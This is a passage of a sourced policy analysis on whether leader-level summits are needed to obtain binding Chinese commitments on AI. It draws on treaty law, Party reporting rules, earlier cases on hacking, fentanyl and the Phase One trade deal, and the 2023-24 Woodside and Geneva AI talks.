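# Leader-level summits and Chinese commitments on artificial intelligence

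## What counts as a binding commitment, and who can make one for China

China and the United States develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments have talked off and on about the risks since 2023. Most of what China has agreed with the United States on AI became public at or just after a summit, here meaning an in-person meeting between Xi Jinping, China's leader, and a US president. Xi met Joe Biden at Woodside, California, in 2023 and in Lima in 2024. He met Donald Trump in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The results include an order to officials to hold talks, a statement on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

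One could conclude from this record that only a summit can produce a binding Chinese commitment on AI. Talks between officials would then achieve little until the two leaders had met and told them what to settle. But if that conclusion is wrong, governments may be waiting for summits to get commitments that a ministry could have signed. The answer depends largely on what "binding" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

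### Three meanings of "binding"

The narrowest meaning of a binding commitment is the legal one, in which two states intend international law to govern the commitment. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the basic rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement of that kind "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Under Article 26 the parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 they cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to perform it. China joined the Convention in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, though Washington accepts much of the content as customary law.

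*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) commits the state to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but its Article 31 adds that carrying them out "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". This gives Chinese officials a ground in domestic law for setting a treaty aside, although Article 27 of the Convention rules out domestic law as a defence. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security, so the exception could apply to an AI treaty.

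In its political sense, "binding" means that a promise constrains a government's own officials. A political commitment, a public promise without legal force, can still work as an order at home. If Xi has endorsed it, a ministry that delays is disobeying him. Chinese media quickly followed Xi's lead at the Woodside summit, though no legal text required them to. Suisheng Zhao, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023), describes how Xi dropped his usual hostile tone there and Chinese media then paused their anti-American rhetoric and began promoting cooperation.

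A commitment can also be binding in a practical sense, if breaking it would harm the country, for example through retaliation, lost trade or the collapse of an arrangement it values. Much depends on whether the other side can detect a breach. Outsiders can count soybean shipments, but they have very little means of checking which people or AI systems take part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

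A commitment can be binding in one of these ways but not in the others. A ministry might sign a valid agreement that other ministries ignore, and a remark by Xi might redirect the whole bureaucracy without creating a legal duty. American commitments differ in similar ways. The U.S. State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) sets out a formal process, the Circular 175 procedure, for treaties and other international agreements. A president's political commitment has no legal force and does not bind a successor. Because China removed its presidential term limit in 2018, a political commitment by Xi may well outlast the corresponding American one.

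### What a meeting leaves behind

The different forms of diplomatic outcome vary greatly in their value as evidence. A signed treaty is the best evidence because both governments have agreed on the wording and accepted that it binds them. A joint statement also shows agreed wording, but it is usually not intended to create legal duties. After many meetings, the two sides agree on no common text, and each issues its own account, or readout, which the other need not have approved. Points that appear in both readouts are decent evidence of an agreement. A fact sheet is weaker, since one government writes it to advertise what it got. The weakest evidence is one official's oral account, which shows only what that official believed, or wanted people to believe, until the other government confirms it.

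Even when two governments use the same phrase, they can mean different things by it. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese accounts of the May 2026 summit, which both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House attached it to "fairness and reciprocity" and to a list of deals, while Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, took it to include keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". In the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it. The White House featured rare earths, which China's main diplomatic readout did not name. The White House also gave a figure of at least $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases for three years, while China's Commerce Ministry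 called the trade and investment results preliminary. Liu points out that China can delay purchases, reclassify them or quietly revise them. Someone who read only the American fact sheet would have thought China had made more commitments, and firmer ones, than China itself had said.

The AI item from that summit started at the bottom of the scale. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recount that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. On May 19 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. This is good evidence that China had agreed to talk, but the evidence for the protocol and its purpose was still Bessent's statement at that point.

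### Who may sign for China

Many people can legally bind China. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their country by virtue of their office at every step in concluding a treaty. An ambassador may adopt the text of a treaty with the host country. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document from the competent authority naming that person as the state's representative, unless the practice of the states concerned shows that they meant to do without one. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it.

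The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, 1990) allows for agreements in three names: the People's Republic of China, its government, or a single government department. For the first two, the Foreign Ministry or another ministry proposes the agreement and drafts the Chinese text, and the State Council, China's cabinet, decides. A department can decide by itself on an agreement in its own name if the matter is within its powers. Its head can then sign without full powers or appoint a representative by letter of authorisation. So a mid-ranking official with a minister's letter of authorisation can conclude an international agreement for China without a summit or Xi's involvement.

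Xi's part in this procedure is small. The law exempts the premier and the foreign minister from producing full powers and does not mention the president, although the Vienna Convention would recognise his signature as head of state. The president ratifies treaties in accordance with decisions of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Only certain agreements require ratification, including political treaties, treaties on territory, and texts that conflict with Chinese law.

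Legally, then, China can be bound without a summit. But the same law has exceptions that matter for AI. If an agreement concerns "matters of major importance" or involves the powers of other departments, the ministry has to take it to the State Council. A serious agreement on AI would probably do both. An incident channel, for instance, might involve the Foreign Ministry, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the security services. The armed forces would be even harder to include, because the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, runs China's military exchanges with other countries and does not answer to the State Council.

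Some treaties must also go above the State Council. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The requirement is broad, covering politics, diplomacy, the economy, society and security.

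### Why officials may still need Xi

Political authority in China lies with the Party, and Xi's power comes much more from leading it than from the presidency. The 2023 foreign relations law gives policy making to a "central leading body for foreign affairs". SOAS China Institute's *China's new Foreign Relations Law* (2023) explains that in Chinese political vocabulary "central" refers to Party organisations, while government ones are "national". This body is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Guoguang Wu's *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (2021) describes how Xi raised it from a "leading small group" to a commission in 2018, with himself as chairman, and how its office came to stand above the Foreign Ministry and coordinate ministries, Party departments and the military. In 2019 a Party plenum declared that the "great power of diplomacy rests in the hands of the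 Party Center". The Asia Society describes the Foreign Ministry as implementing policy more than designing it.

Party control of Chinese diplomacy predates Xi. Zhang Qingmin (2018), in *The Evolution, Characteristics and Challenges of Contemporary China's Diplomatic System*, treats it as the system's most remarkable feature since the founding of the People's Republic, and cites a well-known saying that authority in foreign affairs belongs to the Central Committee. Zhao, writing for USIP, describes a change in who exercises that authority. Deng Xiaoping and his successors built consensus among senior leaders, but Xi has replaced this with what Zhao calls a "Xi-in-command" model.

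Written Party rules also press ordinary officials to wait for instructions. The CCP Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党重大事项请示报告条例》* (2019) sets out when Party organisations and members must ask for instructions or report upward. Article 4 requires them to remember that their authorisation is limited. Article 12 reserves diplomacy, national security and military affairs, among other things, for the Party's central leadership. When a major matter crosses systems, the Party organisations involved must take it jointly to their common superior (Article 10), and they must also refer a major decision upward when they seriously disagree about it (Article 13). If the industry ministry wanted to share test results on a dangerous AI model with Washington and the security ministry objected, neither could overrule the other, so the dispute would go up to someone who could. In a dispute between civilian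 ministries and the military, that person is in practice Xi.

Under Article 44, officials who damage the central leadership's authority by deciding matters reserved for it face disciplinary action. Zhao adds that Xi has put political loyalty ahead of professional skill among diplomats and rewarded a "fighting spirit". A negotiator who concedes a point to the Americans on his own initiative therefore risks being disciplined and being seen as lacking loyalty or fighting spirit.

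However, the same article also punishes officials who shirk responsibility or pass their problems up to superiors, and Article 13 exempts routine work within an organisation's own powers. In an emergency with no time to ask, officials may act first and report afterwards. Chen and Xu (2026), in *习近平党建思想视域下请示报告制度的建构逻辑*, a Chinese study of the system, describe its rules as a way to guide and constrain officials, and also want reforms that would encourage more initiative at lower levels. The regulations apply to the whole Party, in every field. They show what officials can be punished for, but not how often negotiations with the United States have stalled because officials lacked instructions.

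Article 13 also exempts an organisation from asking again about a question its superiors have already clearly answered. A leaders' consensus, the Chinese official phrase for what two heads of state have agreed, probably works in much the same way. Once Xi has approved something with a US president, an official can cite the consensus to colleagues who object, and can defend a concession as obedience. Wang Yi gave officials a consensus to cite on the day Trump's May 2026 visit ended, when he briefed the press on the meeting and its consensus (Sinocism, *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus*). Officials also use the phrase with other countries. The Macau Daily Times reported Wang urging the French president's diplomatic adviser to "step up to implement" the consensuses of the Chinese and French leaders. A summit with an American president is therefore one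 of several sources of this authority.

Chinese officials have a doctrine of head-of-state diplomacy (元首外交), under which the leader's personal meetings set the direction for everyone else's work. A summary of the Party's most recent foreign affairs conference from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a model of diplomacy led by "the strategic guidance of head-of-state diplomacy" among the achievements of Xi's era. Foreign minister Wang Yi called it "the anchor of China's diplomacy" at his March press conference, according to the ministry's *Wang Yi* (2026). In the ministry's *毛宁:2023年中国元首外交亮点纷呈* (2023), its spokesperson credited the Woodside meeting with helping to steady relations with the United States. Scholars in China use similar language, as in China News Service's interview with Wang Dong of Peking University, *Head-of-State Diplomacy Serves as the Anchor of Stability for China-US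 Relations* (2026).

These speakers would praise Xi's meetings whether or not the meetings had changed anything, so their statements are poor evidence that summits cause agreements. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that Chinese officials are expected to trace their work back to the leader and find it useful to do so.

### Cause or stage

The main rival explanation is that leaders use summits to announce agreements that officials and envoys have already negotiated. On this view, agreements cluster around summits because governments choose to reveal them then.

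Some of what is credited to leader-level summits may have had other causes. Wang Dong (2024), in *The San Francisco Vision*, describes the Woodside meeting as the culmination of a series of visits to China by senior US officials that had begun in the summer. MacCarthy and Schonander go further about the 2024 nuclear statement. They argue that neither country's policy depended on the other's, since each already thought it wise to keep humans in control, and that "what was negotiated was the timing and context of the announcement". Zhao attributes Xi's change of tone at Woodside to a deep economic downturn and falling foreign investment, both of which China would have faced without a summit.

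Even if no Chinese official will commit to anything serious on AI without Xi's approval, he could approve a draft in Beijing without meeting the American president. The claim that serious commitments require a summit therefore needs some reason why the meeting itself matters. Perhaps it forces a busy leader to attend to an issue he would otherwise leave alone, or perhaps he will concede certain things only to another leader in person. China may also bargain over the meeting itself. *Honoring consensus holds key* (Zhang Yunbi, 2023) reports that before Woodside, officials and experts presented honouring the consensus from the previous year's summit in Bali as a step toward making the next one possible. If so, the prospect of a summit can lead China to set conditions as well as make concessions.

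Three kinds of evidence would help show whether a summit caused a commitment or only announced it. The first is who drafted the text, and when. Officials' involvement in the drafting proves little, because under the 1990 law ministries draft the Chinese side of a treaty in any case. The order of events is more informative. If envoys exchanged a nearly final text for weeks before the leaders read it out, the summit only announced the commitment. If the drafting began after the leaders gave an instruction, the summit helped produce it. The best evidence that a summit caused a commitment would be a text that officials had been stuck on for months and that was settled only when Xi and the president discussed it.

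The dates on which each side changed its position are also useful, but they are easy to misread. A Chinese concession two weeks before a summit fits the stage view, because officials made it, but it fits the other view equally well, because they may have made it in response to the approaching meeting. The evidence is much clearer when China had already taken the position in public, to another audience and with no summit in prospect, because the US president then only got China to repeat it.

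If working-level talks between the two governments produced nothing when no summit was near and revived once a meeting was scheduled, that would support the strong claim. But leaders also tend to avoid each other when relations are bad, and bad relations can prevent an agreement with or without a summit, so the lack of progress could be due to either bad relations or the absence of a summit. Commitments that China made to other governments or at the United Nations are a clearer comparison, since they were not made to a US president. So are agreements in other fields, such as climate or trade, where the record is longer and more of the bargaining is public.

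## Before AI: what earlier summits obtained from China, 2013–2023

Three American presidents negotiated with Xi over hacking, fentanyl and trade between 2013 and 2023, and outsiders have had time to check what came of China's promises. Xi made the promise on hacking in person in Washington in September 2015, and the one on fentanyl in person in Buenos Aires in December 2018. He sent a vice premier to sign the Phase One trade agreement in January 2020.

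### Commercial hacking, 2015

Barack Obama had wanted a promise on commercial hacking since he met Xi at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. American officials accepted that governments spy on each other for security reasons, but complained that China stole trade secrets to help its own companies. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, count Xi's state visit of September 2015 as his sixth meeting with Obama, so the first five had not produced the promise.

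By the sixth meeting, China had more to lose by refusing. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. Two months later US officials blamed China for a huge data theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of federal employees. On August 30, less than four weeks before Xi's visit, the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese state companies and individuals. Glaser and Vitello read the leak as an attempt to force China to act before he arrived.

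Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at about that time and apparently warned that the issue would spoil the summit. Xi agreed to send a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of the police, the courts and domestic security. Meng was in Washington from September 9 to 12. According to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), he met Rice, the FBI director and the secretary of homeland security. The Diplomat's *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (2015) lists the agencies in his delegation: the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the internet regulator. The list does not include the armed forces, although the five men indicted in 2014 were military officers. Xi had authority over the military and Meng did not, which is one reason a promise covering the whole government probably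 needed Xi.

The talks ended with an all-night session. Fortune (2015) cited press reports that quoted one unnamed official as saying there was "substantial agreement" and said another had explained that the two sides wanted to avoid overshadowing the visit. The United States held back the sanctions. On September 15 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China would hold hackers on its territory accountable, and around the same time the police arrested several people whom China linked to the personnel office theft.

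The promise came on September 25. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) records the two countries' agreement that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" in order to give its companies a competitive advantage. Obama used nearly the same words beside Xi that day, so for once both governments published the same commitment. But the commitment had large gaps. It did not cover spying for security purposes, and to prove a breach, the United States would have to show what the Chinese government knew and what it meant to do with the stolen files. The list also set up a hotline for requests that stalled and a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year starting before the end of 2015. The first meeting took place on December 1 and 2.

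Officials had done most of the drafting. Glaser and Vitello describe intense talks on common cyber language in the run-up to the summit. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi credits the "competent authorities" of both countries with the consensus, while Obama speaks of progress made in the lead-up and "finalized during our meetings". This seems to fit the stage view, in which leaders announce what others have settled, although the summit also influenced the talks, because Xi sent Meng to Washington to protect his state visit. The approaching date and the threatened sanctions seem to have mattered more than anything the two leaders told each other. Xi did make a concession by accepting the American distinction between the two kinds of spying, and some Chinese analysts privately criticised him for it.

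It is much less clear whether the hacking fell because of the promise. The best public data come from FireEye, a security company that firms hire after a break-in. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story about the findings, put the fall at 90 percent in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

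However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after the indictments. FireEye's analysts saw another dip just before Xi's visit, possibly an attempt to avoid bad publicity. They attributed the overall decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military's hacking units, public exposure, and American pressure. Segal (2016) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* that the data did not prove the deal was working. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused. Some of the apparent decline could also be due to hackers getting better at hiding.

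The restraint, whatever its cause, lasted about three years at most. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, whose officials had travelled with Meng. By then Trump had put tariffs on about half of US imports from China, partly over technology theft, so the threat of sanctions may no longer have been much of a deterrent.

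### Fentanyl, 2018–2024

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and traffickers sell as other drugs or mix into them. It is hard to ban because a chemist can alter one part of the molecule to make a new substance, or analogue, that has similar effects but is not on any list of banned drugs. China used to ban these analogues one at a time, so producers could evade each ban by inventing another.

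Chinese officials were adding substances to the list before Xi promised Trump anything. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) press release *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of Carfentanil And Other Fentanyl Compounds* (2017) attributes controls on four fentanyl analogues from March 2017 to continuing cooperation with China. Controls on two precursors, chemicals used to make fentanyl, followed in February 2018, according to DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018). These steps were not wholly independent of the leaders, since Obama and Xi had agreed on stronger drug measures at Hangzhou in September 2016. The UN drugs commission had also voted in March 2017 to control the same two precursors. Still, the Chinese ministries chose the substances and set the dates without a new decision from Xi each time.

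By late 2018, American officials had long been asking China to ban fentanyl-like substances as a class. On December 1, Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires, where both were attending a G20 summit. Trump agreed to postpone for 90 days a tariff increase due on January 1, and Xi agreed to control fentanyl as a class. The White House called Xi's promise "a wonderful humanitarian gesture". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed soon afterwards that China had decided to list all fentanyl-like substances and would start changing its regulations. BSS's *China lists fentanyl as controlled substance in US gesture* (2019), an AFP report, ties the promise to the tariff truce.

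After Xi decided that China would ban the class, officials still had to define it. *Fighting Fentanyl Abuse* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, mentions four months of reclassification procedures. Liu Yuejin, deputy head of the National Narcotics Control Commission, announced the result on April 1, 2019. *China to add fentanyl to controlled narcotics list* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the legal act was a joint notice from the police ministry, the health commission and the medicines regulator. The notice took effect on May 1.

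The notice defined the class by its chemistry. *China* (2019), a summary from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that a substance falls under the ban if one or more listed changes to fentanyl would produce it, such as swapping one chemical group for another of the same family or adding to the ring at the centre of the molecule. Producers could no longer escape the ban by making such a small change. The ban needed no legislative vote because regulations from 2015 already let the agencies add substances to a supplementary list.

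This case offers the best evidence of the three that a summit produced a Chinese commitment. US officials had failed to get the class-wide ban through ordinary channels, Xi agreed to it at a dinner, and the Chinese ministries put it in place five months later. The ministries' progress by November 2018 is not public, and they may have been closer to a ban than the Americans realised. The United States had adopted its own class-wide ban only in February 2018, as a temporary measure.

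The rule probably reduced the trade it covered. When China banned individual analogues, American seizures of those analogues fell, according to DEA data cited in Medical Dialogues' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance* (2019). After the class-wide ban, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell to almost nothing. Chinese suppliers instead sold precursors to Mexican traffickers, who made the drug themselves. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to more than 70,000 in 2021, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Xi had kept his promise to change the law, but in August 2019, three months after the rule took effect, Trump complained that Xi had promised to stop fentanyl sales to the United States and had not done so.

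Police cooperation between the two countries was easier to undo than the 2019 ban on fentanyl analogues. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese police ministry's forensic institute, which did drug analysis, on its export blacklist over alleged abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that this damaged their drug work with the United States. On August 5, 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures, one of which suspended counternarcotics cooperation. China stopped the talks and the exchange of information but kept the ban in force.

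At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restart counternarcotics cooperation through a working group, alongside other agreements on military contacts and AI. The Commerce Department took the forensic institute off the blacklist the next day. The United States obtained this concession with a reward, whereas in 2015 it had used a threat. The working group first met in Beijing on January 30, 2024. In August, the Chinese authorities announced controls on three more fentanyl precursors, 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, effective September 1.

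The UN commission voted to control those three chemicals in March 2022, and as a party to the 1988 UN drug trafficking convention China had to follow. It took about 30 months to do so, compared with 11 after the commission's 2017 vote on the two earlier precursors. The suspension of cooperation is the obvious explanation for the longer delay, although slow paperwork could account for part of it. The Woodside summit therefore led China to meet an obligation it already had. Chinese regulators knew how to carry out that obligation in 2022 but acted only after the leaders had repaired the relationship, which supports the idea that officials need political permission even for technical measures.

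The 2024 controls cannot explain why American overdose deaths started to fall, because the fall began in mid-2023. They may have helped it continue.

### The Phase One trade agreement, 2020

Trump and Xi's truce in Buenos Aires also started the negotiations that led to the Phase One agreement. Vice Premier Liu He, an economist close to Xi, led the Chinese team, which negotiated with US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. Talks broke down in May 2019 and restarted after the two presidents met in Osaka in June. The two sides announced a deal on December 13, two days before another round of American tariffs was due.

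Xi did not attend the signing at the White House on January 15, 2020. Steptoe's *United States and China Sign Phase One Trade Agreement* reports that Trump signed for the United States and Liu for China, and that Liu read out a letter from Xi. Liu clearly had Xi's backing, but he did not need a summit to conclude the most detailed of the three agreements. RealClearWorld's *What's Inside Phase One China-U.S. Deal?* (2020) describes a 96-page text with eight chapters, on subjects from intellectual property to currency policy.

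The trade chapter contained the promise Trump cared about most. Under the agreement, China "shall ensure" that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 exceed 2017 levels by a combined total of at least $200 billion. The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022) puts the total commitment at $502.4 billion over the two years and actual purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57 percent. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have come to $302.4 billion, about $14 billion more than China bought.

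These figures come from Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases throughout. *Trump's trade deal with China* (Hiltzik, 2022) reports Bown's conclusion that China bought none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic was one reason, since it closed factories and nearly ended business travel and tourism, which count as American service exports. Airlines also stopped buying Boeing's 737 Max after two crashes, and carmakers moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States to avoid tariffs.

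But the targets were doubtful from the start. China had been importing about $8 billion of American energy a year, and the agreement called for $52 billion over two years. Oil executives told Trump's aides that they could not supply that much. Hiltzik thinks both governments probably knew that China would miss the target. If so, they set it for the sake of the announcement, and it is weak evidence of how China treats promises it expects to keep.

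The agreement's enforcement procedure did not help. A complaint went up through officials to Lighthizer and Liu, and if they failed to settle it, the complaining side could impose tariffs or take other measures. If the other government thought those measures were in bad faith, its only remedy was to withdraw. The text also acknowledged that buyers would act on commercial considerations and that market conditions might affect the timing of purchases. The United States never imposed tariffs under the procedure. Doing so would have put at risk the part of the deal that had worked, which was the halt in tariff escalation. In The Diplomat's interview *Chad Bown* (2022), Bown said this halt was probably the agreement's greatest benefit, and neither side imposed new tariffs in 2020 or 2021.

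China did carry out some of the other chapters. It had agreed to let foreigners fully own securities firms by April 1, 2020, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission met that deadline. The commission had already scheduled the change for December 2020, so the agreement brought it forward by eight months. People remember the missed purchases, though. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Lowy Institute cited them as a reason to expect little from China's new purchase commitments.

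### Why the informal promise did better

The Phase One agreement was formally the strongest of the three promises. It had signatures, numerical targets and a dispute procedure, and anyone could check the purchases each month in customs data. The fentanyl promise was a few sentences in two governments' separate accounts of a dinner. Yet China wrote the fentanyl promise into law within five months and missed the central Phase One target by more than 40 percent. Easy verification was evidently not enough to make China comply, at least where the United States had little wish to punish a breach.

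The biggest difference between the promises was how much of the outcome Beijing controlled. Three agencies could ban fentanyl analogues by publishing a notice, and the securities regulator could lift an ownership limit the same way, but no agency could guarantee $502.4 billion of purchases. Beijing can press state companies to buy soybeans or gas, but it does not control the number of tourists, the supply of American oil or the safety record of the 737 Max. The hacking promise was in between. Xi could order his military and security services to stop, but FireEye found that Chinese hackers also included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, and doubted that the state directed all of them. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

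The bargaining looked more alike. In 2015, 2018 and 2019, China faced a deadline for avoiding either sanctions around a state visit or a tariff increase. Each time, it made its promise before the deadline or, at Buenos Aires, in exchange for postponing it. Meng and Liu were both senior enough to settle terms and be sure of Xi's support. Fentanyl fits this pattern less well, since no known envoy handled it separately in 2018 and it was one item in a larger trade bargain.

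Another remark from the 2015 visit shows that a leader's word may achieve little without this preparation. Standing next to Obama, Xi said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, the disputed reefs in the South China Sea where it was building bases. Glaser and Vitello report that this surprised the Obama administration. No envoy had negotiated the statement, and for months Chinese officials declined to define "militarization". Some said in private that Xi had only meant to reassure Obama. By 2018 American news organisations were reporting Chinese missiles on three of the reefs. Xi made the statement on the same day as the hacking promise and with the same authority, but nobody had agreed what it required or which agency would carry it out.

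Repeated promises are also a warning sign. In a March 2018 report, excerpted by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the US Trade Representative counted at least eight occasions since 2010 on which China had committed to end aspects of its technology transfer regime, under which foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. The 2015 outcome list includes one such commitment, along with the hacking promise. The United States was still asking for the same thing in 2020, when technology transfer became a chapter of the Phase One trade agreement.

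## Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024: leaders order talks and officials reach no agreement

Biden and Xi first agreed to official talks on AI at Woodside on November 15, 2023. The Americans had wanted the talks more than the Chinese did. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council (NSC), recalled that Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls and the growing competition over AI. By his account, they changed their minds once they saw that other countries wanted the two strongest AI powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside. American pressure before the summit may have helped persuade them, but they gave up very little by agreeing.

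### One sentence at Woodside

The White House devoted one sentence to AI in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (American Presidency Project, 2023), reporting that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions AI several times but never its risks. Xi names AI, along with climate change, as an emerging area of common interest, and later as a field for cooperation. The agreement appears in a list of areas for more dialogue and cooperation, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". A brief notice from Xinhua, the official news agency, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), also omits the subject of the talks.

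Both governments reported an agreement to hold talks, so there is little doubt that they made one, but they described its purpose differently. Biden told reporters that experts would discuss "risk and safety issues", while a Chinese official relying on Xi's remarks could reasonably have prepared to discuss cooperation. The two accounts also contained the dispute that later came up in Geneva. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were holding back China's technological progress. Biden said he would keep acting to stop advanced American technology from being used against the United States.

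The agreement on AI was vaguer than the others the leaders reached that day. They set up a working group on fentanyl and named the military talks they were reviving. For AI, they did not specify the officials' rank, a date or a question to settle. The summit mandate, meaning the leaders' decision to give officials a specific task, required only that the two sides meet.

Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The exclusive, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two sources. Neither government's readout contained such a pledge.

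Other observers had been sceptical from the start. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge. He had heard there might be a working group, and that the Chinese side wanted to use it to complain about technology controls. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* noted that the Biden administration had already set up similar groups with China on economic and financial issues.

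Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) gave several reasons why a ban was unlikely. American law arguably prevents a president from accepting one without Congress. China defines autonomous weapons as only those systems that have no human oversight and cannot be shut off, so it can support a ban and still build most of what a military would want. The nuclear half of the pledge also had problems. Two days before the summit, a State Department official explained that the United States had removed a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI because the promise might have kept other countries from signing.

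Still, the newspaper's sources may have been right about nuclear weapons but too early. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, says that Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control took more than a year to negotiate. He does not say exactly when the negotiation began, but his account puts its start at about the time of Woodside or earlier. If the subject was already under discussion, the two presidents met in person without settling it.

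### Six months to arrange a meeting

Sullivan and Wang Yi reviewed progress on the Woodside agreements in Bangkok on January 26 and 27, 2024. By then the two countries' top military officers had spoken by video, defence officials had held talks in Washington, and the counternarcotics group was about to start work. The AI talks were further behind. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), an American official said they should take place "sometime in the spring" but had no date to give. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) also mentioned only next steps towards a dialogue in the spring.

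In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing, where he and Wang agreed to hold the two countries' first formal talks on AI, according to the Reuters story *US, China to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024). The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, almost exactly six months after the summit.

The presidents, Sullivan and Blinken all had to raise the matter with China before mid-ranking officials spent a day exchanging views. This may suggest that Chinese officials do little on AI without repeated instructions from above. The AI talks may also just have taken more work to set up, because officials had to invent a format and find the right people on each side, whereas the military and drug talks revived contacts that China had cut off in 2022.

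American officials kept expectations low. One told reporters that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that officials did not expect a joint statement. The Washington Post quoted an official as saying, "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here". An official declined to say whether nuclear weapons would be a priority.

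Washington also said before the talks that it would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and that its "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation".

### Who went to Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the U.S. delegation. It also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls.

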